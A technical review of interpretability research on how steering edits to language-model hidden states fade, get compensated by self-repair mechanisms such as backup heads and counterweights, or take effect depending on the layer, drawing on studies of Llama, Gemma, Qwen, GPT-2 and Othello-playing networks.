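Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, followed an edit without using a probe. They added a steering vector v to one sentence's tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracted the hidden states of an unedited run, and measured how much of the difference still pointed along v:

component along v = (edited state − unedited state) · v / ‖v‖

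The component along v decayed roughly exponentially over the later layers. This is better evidence of an active response than a disc that flips back, because the component is an absolute length. It shrinks only when blocks write against v, not when the residual stream grows.

Hahami and colleagues gave the model ten sentences, added the vector to one of them, and asked which one had changed. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time when the edit was at layer 2, but did no better than chance (10%) when it was at layers 11 to 20. They argue that late edits fail partly because they decay before they can affect the answer.

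Attenuation alone cannot be the explanation, because it predicts that the model should do better with late edits. An early edit has more layers in which to fade. If each layer removes a tenth of the remaining component, an edit at layer 2 passes through 29 more layers and keeps about 5% of its strength, while one at layer 20 passes through 11 and keeps about 31%. The late edit arrives stronger at any constant rate of decay.

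Hahami and colleagues' other explanation is more convincing. The model has to identify which sentence changed, carry that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into a number. In a version with five sentences, they edited layer 2 and found that every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention most strongly toward the edited sentence. They then applied the unembedding to intermediate hidden states to see when the answer emerged. Accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An edit at layer 20 would leave only 11 layers for this process. An early edit can fade without affecting the answer once attention has passed on the information about its location.

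The size of the edits may also matter. Hahami and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 and multiplied it by the same set of strengths at every layer, so the later edits were probably smaller relative to the hidden state. Adding the vector again at every layer from 20 onward would help separate these explanations, because if the model still failed when the vector could not fade, attenuation would not be the reason. Scaling the vector to the length of the hidden state would test whether the late edits were too small.

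Even if the component along v shrinks, the concept may still be present, because later layers may have moved it to a different direction and cleared the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts measured especially strong redirection at layer 2, where Hahami and colleagues made their most successful edits.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) shows that an edit can still affect the output after later layers change its direction. It tested a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to report when a steering vector had been added to its hidden states. As the resulting disturbance moved through the network, it rotated toward a direction shared by many concepts. The study used a simple linear formula to predict the disturbance's final form, then inserted that prediction directly at layer 41, skipping layers 28 to 40. The model reported steering with a probability of 0.50, about the same as after an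 ordinary edit. Inserting the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.33, close to the 0.31 for random noise of the same length. Measuring only the component along the original vector would therefore have missed the part that drove the report. However, the fine-tuning may have created this mechanism, since it trained the model to detect such edits.

A concept can become unreadable to a probe while the network still uses it in another form. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives an example in which trained vectors that still worked in early layers produced changes almost at right angles to the vectors trained for later layers.

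### Activation plateaus

Other experiments suggest that attenuation depends on the size of the edit, rather than being a steady loss at each layer, as it has appeared so far. Small changes seem to have little effect until they cross a threshold. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually change one input's hidden state into another's. The later layers barely react for most of the way, a stretch called an *activation plateau*, and then shift suddenly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that these stable regions form during training and become more sharply defined with further training and in larger models.

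Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether these plateaus are narrower along concept directions. They started from the theory that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts' directions must then overlap a little, so each active concept produces some noise along the others. A network that computes with such concepts must suppress this noise while still responding to real signals, so it should react more readily to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push along a blend of two.

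To test this, they rotated hidden states at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measured how far the states moved at the second-to-last layer. The edit breaks the plateau when this movement passes a set threshold. They found the breaking point for each of two directions and then for blends of the two. If a and b are the amounts of each direction in a blend, measured in units of the amount that breaks the plateau alone, the breaking points lie close to the curve

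aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

When p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, so a blend breaks the plateau at the same size as a pure direction. When p is larger, a blend needs a bigger push. An even blend needs a total size of √2 · 2^(−1/p), which is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.41 when p is infinite.

For concept directions such as wealth, gender and verb tense, the median p was 2.30. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for differences between the hidden states of randomly paired texts, the control most similar to a real steering vector. As the researchers rotated the concept directions toward random ones, p fell steadily to about 2. Concept directions gave values above 2 in all six language models tested.

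This is consistent evidence that the models treat concept directions differently from other directions, but the difference is small. An exponent of 2.3 means that an even blend of two concepts needs a push only about 5% larger than a single concept does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their directions only approximate the ones the models use. In a toy network where they knew the true directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions until their cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8.

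The plateaus may have another cause. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that a network might learn general robustness to small changes, or might pull unusual hidden states back toward typical ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial hidden states, assembled from sparse autoencoder features, lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. A network may therefore respond differently to an edit that pushes a state well outside its usual range than to a small edit to an ordinary state.

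Random hardware errors give weaker evidence of the same robustness. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in the activations of three language models. On a multiple-choice test, errors in the first 29 of one model's 32 blocks left accuracy between 81.3% and 82.2%, while errors in the last three lowered it to about 80.3%. They attribute the difference to later layers correcting the errors. But the model scored 85.2% without errors, so early errors still lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 points, compared with about 4.9 for late ones. They also measured only the model's answers, and a flipped bit might not change any concept.

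When there is a plateau, doubling the strength of a concept edit can much more than double its effect. The Jacobian estimate from the previous section can also badly underestimate the effect of an edit large enough to leave the plateau, because a Jacobian calculated on the flat part describes the weak response there.

Concept edits can change the output even when made in an early layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated hidden states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B by 30 degrees toward the concept of poverty, which moves a state by about half its length. In their sample output, the model continued a neutral sentence about meeting someone by describing a man too poor to buy food. They give only a few samples, so the success rate is unknown.

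The threshold also depends on the edit layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the edit from the measurement. An edit that is too weak to have much effect downstream when made at layer 2 may therefore be strong enough at a later layer.

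## Ablation experiments on self-repair

Probe readings can show that an edit fades in later layers, but rarely which components are responsible. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component's output from a forward pass, or replace it with something uninformative, and record how later components change. When those changes partly make up for the missing output, researchers call the effect *self-repair*.

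### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

Because attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, the logit of a given next token is close to a sum with one term per component. A component's *direct effect* is its own term in that sum, meaning what it contributes along the direct path while everything else stays fixed. The *total effect* of an ablation is the change in the logit when later components are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

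self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components relied on the head and now do worse.

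There are three common kinds of ablation. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation uses its average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input.

A positive gap does not reveal how the repair happened. Let P be a component that adds 1 to a logit, and compare two possible networks:

| Mechanism | Before ablating P | After ablating P | Change in the logit |
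|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | P adds 1, a later component adds 0 | P adds 0, the later component adds 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Erasure | P adds 1, a later component adds −0.7 | P adds 0, the later component adds 0 | −0.3 |

In both networks, the direct effect falls by 1 but the logit falls by only 0.3, so self-repair is 0.7. In the first network, a component becomes active when P is removed. In the second, a component that was already cancelling most of P's contribution has nothing left to cancel. Much of the later disagreement about self-repair is about which of these mechanisms is more common.

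### From backup heads to copy suppression

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a book to". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name (here, Ann) to the output. When the researchers knocked these heads out, backup name movers, which do not normally copy the name, began to do so. The researchers also found negative name movers, which lower the score of the name that the name movers raise, and speculated that these help the model avoid being overconfident when it is wrong.

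McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, the 32-layer Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after each ablation.

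In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. This compensation by a later attention layer is called the *Hydra effect*. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less once the ablation had weakened that answer. The two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

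Attention did a larger share of the repair after early ablations, but by layer 23 the MLPs did almost all of it. At that layer, the amount of repair also closely tracked the size of the loss, and a linear fit explained 92% of the variation. Very late layers have few layers after them to respond. Repair is harder to assess for the earliest layers because they have almost no direct effect to restore. They influence the answer through later layers, so the 70% figure is of little use for predicting what happens to an early edit.

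Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could therefore train the rest to compensate. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it.

The negative name movers explain part of the self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero). If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's score. This *copy suppression* accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. It also produces self-repair, because ablating an overconfident name mover leaves the head with less to suppress, so part of the lost score comes back. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to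 this mechanism.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The early studies used narrow sets of prompts, and the Hydra experiments removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, mainly by resampling, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the ablated head, so the model did better without it. For other heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation.

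Part of the repair came from normalisation and did not require any later head or neuron to change its output. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the final hidden state, and the last normalisation step then enlarges all the remaining logits. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges everything by 2%. Removing the head then leaves a logit of 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5.

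Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the rescaling from normalisation enlarged the logits in about 91% of cases after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation offset about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. They treat that figure as a rough guide because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average.

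Individual MLP neurons also contributed to self-repair. After a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B was ablated, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the most responsive neuron typically lowered the correct word's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, which is the erasure pattern. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

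Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, but they offered a hypothesis, *iterative inference*, for why models might have it. On this view, the hidden state is a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. If one head fails to make a correction, the stream still contains the signal that the correction is needed, and a later head can make it.

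Some of their evidence supports this. When they fed the backup name movers the hidden state that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. A head in GPT-2 Medium also contributed less when the researchers added its own output to its input, as if its contribution were already present. But they noted informally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to be repaired at all.

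### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a simpler explanation of self-repair, in which the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component and ablation merely releases that opposition.

Fully removing P cannot distinguish the two mechanisms because both give the same result, as the table above shows. They differ at intermediate signal strengths, so the researchers varied the signal by degrees. The output of a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal drops below some level and then rise, while the output of a component that opposes the signal in proportion should change linearly with the signal.

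The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), which were prompted to say whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The outcome measure was the verdict margin, the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the *core*, accounted for much of the margin. Replacing their values with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 52.7% to 56.6%.

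The dose λ measures how far the experimenter has moved the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the partner's value, which the researchers call full inversion.

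For example, let a = 6 and a′ = 2, so m = 4 and a′ − a = −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 2(4 − 6)/(−4) = +1, and setting it to 2 gives −1. Zero ablation, which is meant to delete the signal, sets the neuron to 0 and gives a dose of −2, well past the −1 that corresponds to the opposite answer.

Mean ablation can also be far from neutral. If the neuron's average is 3.5, the dose for this pair is −0.25, which is close to neutral, but for a pair with activations 4.1 and 3.9 it is −5. When the replacement comes from the same task, resample ablation is about equally likely to keep the signal or reverse it, since a statement with the same answer leaves it near +1 and one with the opposite answer sends it near −1.

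Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. A direction here is a fixed vector that some unit writes to the stream, with a strength that depends on the input. Of the 81 they tested downstream of the core, 54 were single MLP neurons and the rest were finer parts of attention heads or MLPs. To get a direction's contribution E, they replaced its strength with the value it takes on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Positive values of E support the correct verdict and negative values oppose it. Between full inversion and the normal state, the results followed

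E = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. The direction is a *counterweight* if γ is negative, because it opposes the core's signal, and a *relay* if γ is positive, because it passes the signal on.

The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The formula gives E = −2.95 in the untouched model, −1.79 at the neutral dose and −0.63 at full inversion. The measured values were about −2.87 in the untouched model and −0.5 at full inversion. This neuron therefore lowers the correct answer's margin by almost 3 logits before any ablation, and by less as the core's signal weakens. Only about 39% of its normal opposition comes from the core.

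Of the 81 directions, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at +½ and −½ before collecting them. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation (out-of-sample R²), depending on the model. The researchers could also partly predict the size of γ from the model's weights alone, by checking how well the vector that the core writes lines up with what a later direction reads, but they could not tell this way whether the direction was a counterweight or a relay.

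Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights they checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is compatible with the earlier figure of about 30% because deleting an output tends to shorten the hidden state, while swapping in the partner's value may not. They say their result does not apply to deletions. Some of their counterweights also switched from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, which normalisation cannot explain because rescaling cannot reverse a sign.

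### Backups that were already active

The dose law gives another way to interpret the original backup heads. Suppose a head has an own value of +0.1 and a γ of −0.1. In the untouched model the two cancel, so the head appears idle. Removing the core's signal takes λ to 0, so the head contributes 0.1 and appears to have switched on, even though its response to the core hasn't changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small, using two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten known heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of these seven as backups. The copy suppression head had the strongest response, with a γ of −0.89, seven times that of the next head. Two other backup heads did not respond measurably. The tenth head had a curved response, which became nearly straight once the researchers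 also controlled the copy suppression head.

The case for standing opposition is good for the components they tested, I would say stronger than for self-repair in general.

The doses at ±½ lie between doses the researchers had already used, so predicting the response at them shows that it is smooth but not that it is exactly linear. A curve through the same three points predicted it better. The researchers also chose directions whose output favours or suppresses words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. They do not rule out a true backup that barely responds to the core in the normal state and activates only under ablation.

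The law also fails for doses outside the range from +1 to −1. For the Qwen neuron above, the line predicts a contribution of 1.7 at a dose of −3 and 6.3 at −7, but the measured values were about 3.1 and 4.4. For most directions, the response levels off beyond full inversion. All the evidence from the four larger models comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single answer token.

Rushing and Nanda's resample ablations would have moved the signal by different amounts on different tokens, which could explain some of the noise they saw. No one has yet tested this explanation on ordinary text. Even if it is correct, it would not rule out the normalisation effect, so at least two mechanisms remain.

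A newer experiment also points to more than one route. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. This also reduced copy suppression, as standing opposition predicts, but it did not make the backup heads contribute more. The backup heads' response must depend on something else that changes under full ablation, perhaps a signal that arrives through other components. That could still be a standing response, since the dose law covers indirect routes.

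### What opposing components mean for concept edits

None of these experiments edited a concept in the whole hidden state, so applying their results to concept edits requires inference. An edit made before a compensating component would change that component's input, and the component's response would offset part of the edit. A later edit would avoid this offset because the component would already have written its output.

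Suppose a concept has the value +1 and adds that amount to the output directly, while later counterweights add −0.3 times the value. The output is 0.7. Now change the concept to −1:

- Before the counterweights, the edit gives −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, a change of 1.4.
- After the counterweights, it gives −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, a change of 2.

The late edit has more effect, partly because the counterweights' response to the old value is still in the stream and now pushes in the same direction as the edit. But the early edit gives the more natural result, because the network would also output −0.7 if it had computed the value −1 itself. Counterweights like these weaken an edit without restoring the old value, so they cannot by themselves explain why an Othello disc returns to its original colour.

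The true-or-false experiments show both effects. Even when the core was fully inverted, the models still favoured the correct answer on average. In Gemma, one counterweight had by then begun to support the correct answer, restoring 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Qwen, the strongest counterweight still opposed the correct answer, so it cannot have kept the answer correct. Much of the verdict evidently reached the output by routes that bypassed the core.

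The strongest counterweights were also in very late layers. Counting layers from zero, the core neurons in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 22 and 24, and the strongest counterweight is in layer 27. In Mistral-7B, the core neurons are in layers 19 and 20, and the strongest counterweight is in layer 31. Both counterweights are in their model's last layer. If this is typical, a middle-layer edit does not avoid the counterweights, and an edit made after them has almost no network left to act on. The pattern may partly reflect the choice of directions, since a direction that writes recognisable answer words is likely to be near the output.

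An edit also differs from an ablation in ways that could change the response. Ablating a head or neuron changes one component's output, while editing the hidden state may alter several copies of a concept at once, or move along a direction that the counterweights do not respond to. A strong edit may fall outside the range where the dose law holds. Relays would also strengthen an early edit, so its net effect depends on the balance between relays and counterweights for that concept.

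Ahmad and colleagues also conjecture that an edit made through a probe could push the output the wrong way. A counterweight's activity rises and falls with the concept, so a probe may include it in the concept's representation, and the edit could then strengthen the counterweight. They have not tested this.

### Recovery while the model writes

The self-repair described so far happens within one forward pass, which produces one token. A model that writes a longer answer can also recover across passes, because each token it produces becomes input for the next pass. That token enters at the bottom of the network, so even layers below the edit can process evidence that the answer has gone wrong.

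McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, observed this kind of recovery in Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model to explain ordinary tasks while adding a steering vector for an unrelated concept at layer 33 of 80, on every token it generated. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, they asked how to calculate probabilities while steering with a vector from a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation of probability.

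The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and the restart led to a better answer in 3.8% of them. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families improved on a first attempt less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count includes only restarts that the model put into words, so it misses any unannounced return to the topic.

The off-topic text itself seems to trigger most restarts. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them as its own, without steering. The model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in the matched steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. The model therefore does not need to detect the edit in its hidden states to restart, and the continuing edit makes recovery harder.

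It is less clear why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers scored the relevance of steered continuations under three conditions. The average was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal response to the steering. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, which suggests that those features contribute to restarting but does not show what keeps the model on topic afterwards.

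This recovery provides little evidence about the best layer for an edit, because the main experiments steered each model at only one layer. It does affect how to measure an edit's success. A low score on a complete answer could mean that later layers weakened the edit in every forward pass, or that the edit worked until the model processed its own output and corrected it. The logits for the first generated token distinguish these two cases, because the model has not yet generated any text to correct.

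## Experiments on edits in the last layers

An edit after the last block adds a multiple of one fixed list of scores to the logits, apart from an overall rescaling. No counterweight can oppose it, but the network also has no computation left in which to act on the new value. Such an edit can be too narrow in two ways. Suppose a model is answering questions about a traveller in Italy, and an editor wants to move her to Japan:

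- **Few tokens.** The edit raises the same short list of tokens, such as "Japan" and "Japanese", whatever the question. It should raise "Tokyo" when the question is about the capital and "yen" when it is about money.
- **Stale conclusions.** Earlier layers have already worked out "euro" from "Italy", and the edit leaves that conclusion in the hidden state.

Comparing the changed logits across many prompts reveals the first problem. Detecting the second requires a question whose answer depends on the concept but doesn't name it.

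### One trained vector per layer

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* is the most detailed study of last-layer edits. The researchers trained a separate steering vector for each layer of two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers), and kept the models' weights fixed. Each vector started at zero. At every training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems with the vector added to its hidden states. A program checked the final answers, and training adjusted the vector to make the correct solutions more likely. This form of reinforcement learning needs no concept labels, so the vector can point in any direction that raises accuracy.

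The researchers then tested each vector on six mathematics benchmarks, including recent AIME competition papers. These are the mean accuracies, in percent:

| What training changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 (17th) | 24.7 (10th) |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
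| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All of the model's weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, the last-layer vector alone achieved about half of the gain from training all the weights, and in Llama it achieved a fifth. A vector one block earlier achieved 77% of the gain in Qwen and 57% in Llama.

Part of these gains has little to do with mathematics, because the models sampled each token in proportion to its probability, which hurts an untrained model badly. When the models always took the most likely token instead, accuracy rose from 14.3 to 24.8 for unedited Qwen and from 11.7 to 21.5 for unedited Llama. Qwen's last-layer vector still helped under this rule, raising accuracy to 38.7, but Llama's small gain disappeared, with accuracy at 21.6.

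Accuracy also varied from layer to layer. Vectors at Qwen's 24th and 25th layers reached only about 21, far below those at neighbouring layers. The researchers trained more vectors at slightly later points, and accuracy recovered once they inserted the vector just after the next layer's first normalisation step, which had limited the earlier vectors' effect. A weak result at one layer can therefore be caused by normalisation and be poor evidence of what the layer represents.

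### What the last two vectors change

Multiplying Qwen's last-layer vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the vector promotes. The top token was "To", and across 1,000 problems the vector raised the probability of "To" mostly at the first word of the answer. The researchers then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

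So most of the effect came from one word. An answer that opens with "To" presumably tends to continue with "To solve this" and a worked solution. In a single forward pass, the edit's effect is as narrow as the algebra implies, but the chosen token becomes input to the next pass, where it can affect every layer. A last-layer edit can therefore change a whole answer if the answer depends on one early word.

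In Llama, the favoured opening word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding "Step" after the prompt worked better than the vector. The researchers suggest this is because a last-layer vector keeps acting after the first token and disturbs later steps of the solution.

A vector at the second-to-last layer has one block to pass through. To find out which part of that block mattered, the researchers added the same vector at three different points in Qwen:

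1. Before the block, as in training, it gave the full gain.
2. Between attention and the MLP, it kept over half of the gain.
3. After the block, it did about as well as the last-layer vector.

Most of the extra benefit therefore came from the MLP. The rest passed through a single attention head, but not because the head moved information between tokens. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, and the weights aⱼ sum to 1. If the vector adds the same amount c to the value vⱼ at every position, then

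Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + c

The head passes on c no matter what it attends to, so its effect is to add another fixed vector before the MLP. A vector trained directly at that point reached 38.8, at least as good as the original's 36.9. In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head explained the rest. A vector trained after attention again matched the original (19.9 against 20.1).

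The MLP matters because it is nonlinear, so the same added vector can affect the output differently in different contexts, which the unembedding cannot do. With this vector, Qwen still favoured "To" at the start, but it also replaced "solution" with "calculations" in one sentence and began a line of commented code in another. These are still changes in wording and layout, but they no longer involve the same few tokens everywhere.

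### How the early vectors reach the output

If every block removed a fifth of any edit, as in the toy model, a vector added after Qwen's first layer would keep only 0.8²⁷, or about 0.2%, of its strength after the remaining 27 blocks. Yet the first-layer vector achieved 70% of the gain from full training. Attenuation at the same fixed rate in every direction cannot easily explain that result.

The researchers also tracked each vector's effect through the network by subtracting the hidden states of an unedited run from those of the edited run. They used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) to measure how closely the shift at each token matched the average shift. The shifts from Qwen's first-layer vector became less uniform in later layers but kept a common direction. Their similarity was 0.96 one layer later, drifted down to 0.31 near the end, and rose to 0.57 at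 the last layer.

At the output, the average shifts from edits at every layer except the last were similar to one another, with cosines of at least 0.75. The last layer's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Reinforcement learning apparently produced a different kind of solution when no blocks remained after the edit than when at least one did.

Even so, the early vectors did not turn into the later ones as they passed through the layers in between, since the shifts they produced were almost orthogonal to the later vectors. Different directions might still have the same effect, so the researchers trained more vectors at two middle layers, each orthogonal to those already found at that layer. Accuracy fell with each new vector, which suggests that vectors trained at different depths use different mechanisms.

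These results don't rule out attenuation. Cosines ignore length, so a shift could shrink while keeping its direction, and training could have made an early vector long enough to survive the shrinking. The task also had no correct value for later layers to restore. A network can recompute an Othello position or a count of mask tokens from its input, but the input contains no such fact to contradict a push toward careful working. The vectors do show that a single early edit can affect the output when someone optimises it to do so.

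### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Edits along probe directions often work less well. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model's representation of happiness at one layer, using the weights of a linear probe. The probe's reading changed at the edited layer, but the change vanished a few layers later and the model's behaviour stayed the same.

A short calculation suggests why the two kinds of vector differ. Let u be the direction in the final hidden state that decides the output, and let J be the Jacobian of the layers in between. A small edit d changes the output by about

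u · (J d) = (Jᵀu) · d

so the most effective edit of a given length points along Jᵀu. A probe's direction w depends only on how hidden states with and without the concept differ at one layer, and J plays no part in its training. Reinforcement learning scores answers after the later layers have processed the edit, so J does shape the result.

That is a possible explanation, but the comparison is loose because the happiness probe and the mathematics vectors came from different tasks. Training a happiness vector at the layer where the probe failed would be a fairer test.

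A direction that detects a concept perfectly can still fail to steer the model as intended. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 of 26, a probe and the mean difference between the two sets of hidden states both separated invented places from real ones perfectly. But adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. They also built a direction from the unembedding rows of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately". Adding it at layers 20 to 25 cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

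This cautious-words direction also separated invented places from real ones, yet its cosine with the direction that promotes refusal was only 0.12. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found even smaller cosines, between 0.01 and 0.09, when it compared probes for the values a text emphasises with vectors that change that emphasis in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine does not predict steerability, so a low cosine does not by itself explain why a probe-based edit fails. Independently built directions were nearly at right angles even for a behaviour that was easy to steer. Many different directions can detect the same thing, and the only way to find out whether one also changes the output is to try it.

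### Conclusions the network has already drawn

The clearest tests of stale conclusions use board games, where the experimenter knows what the network should infer. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks the same size as Othello-GPT on pairs of Othello-like games. In one pair, both games had the ordinary rules, but the names of the squares were scrambled in the second. The network's hidden states for the two games matched almost perfectly after a rotation fitted to data from all layers at once.

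They then fed in a game with ordinary names, rotated the hidden state at one layer, and checked the predicted moves against the scrambled names. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is uniform guessing. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9 because the network gave high probability to the wrong names. Rotating at any layer from 1 to 7 brought the score close to 1 throughout the game. At layer 8, the last layer, the score began high and fell as the game went on.

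Chawla and colleagues explain that a rotation at layers 1 to 7 converts the computation to the new names before it finishes, so the remaining layers use them. A rotation at layer 8 can only relabel the output. This is enough for the first moves, but later hidden states contain more information about the board, all of it computed under the old names.

This explanation cannot be complete. The two games have the same rules, so exchanging the names turns correct predictions for one into correct predictions for the other. A perfect relabelling at the output would therefore work at any point in the game. The rotation must fit the last layer badly, as the researchers also suggest, because it was a compromise across all layers and late layers are more specialised. Fitting a new rotation to layer 8 alone would show how much of the decline is due to the late position itself.

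A second pair of games provides better evidence because the two games have different rules. In the variant DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, so the same moves lead to a different board. The researchers took openings that are legal in both games and added a vector pointing toward DelFlank. At layers 2 and 3, this produced about 75% of the largest possible shift toward DelFlank's moves early in the game, and about 30% by move 30. At layer 5, it had almost no effect.

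The early edit also changed the network's representation of the board. After an edit at layer 2, the accuracy of a probe reading DelFlank's board at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%, so the layers in between had partly recomputed the position under the new rules. By layer 5 the network had already computed the ordinary board, and editing which game it represented at that point did not make it recompute the position.

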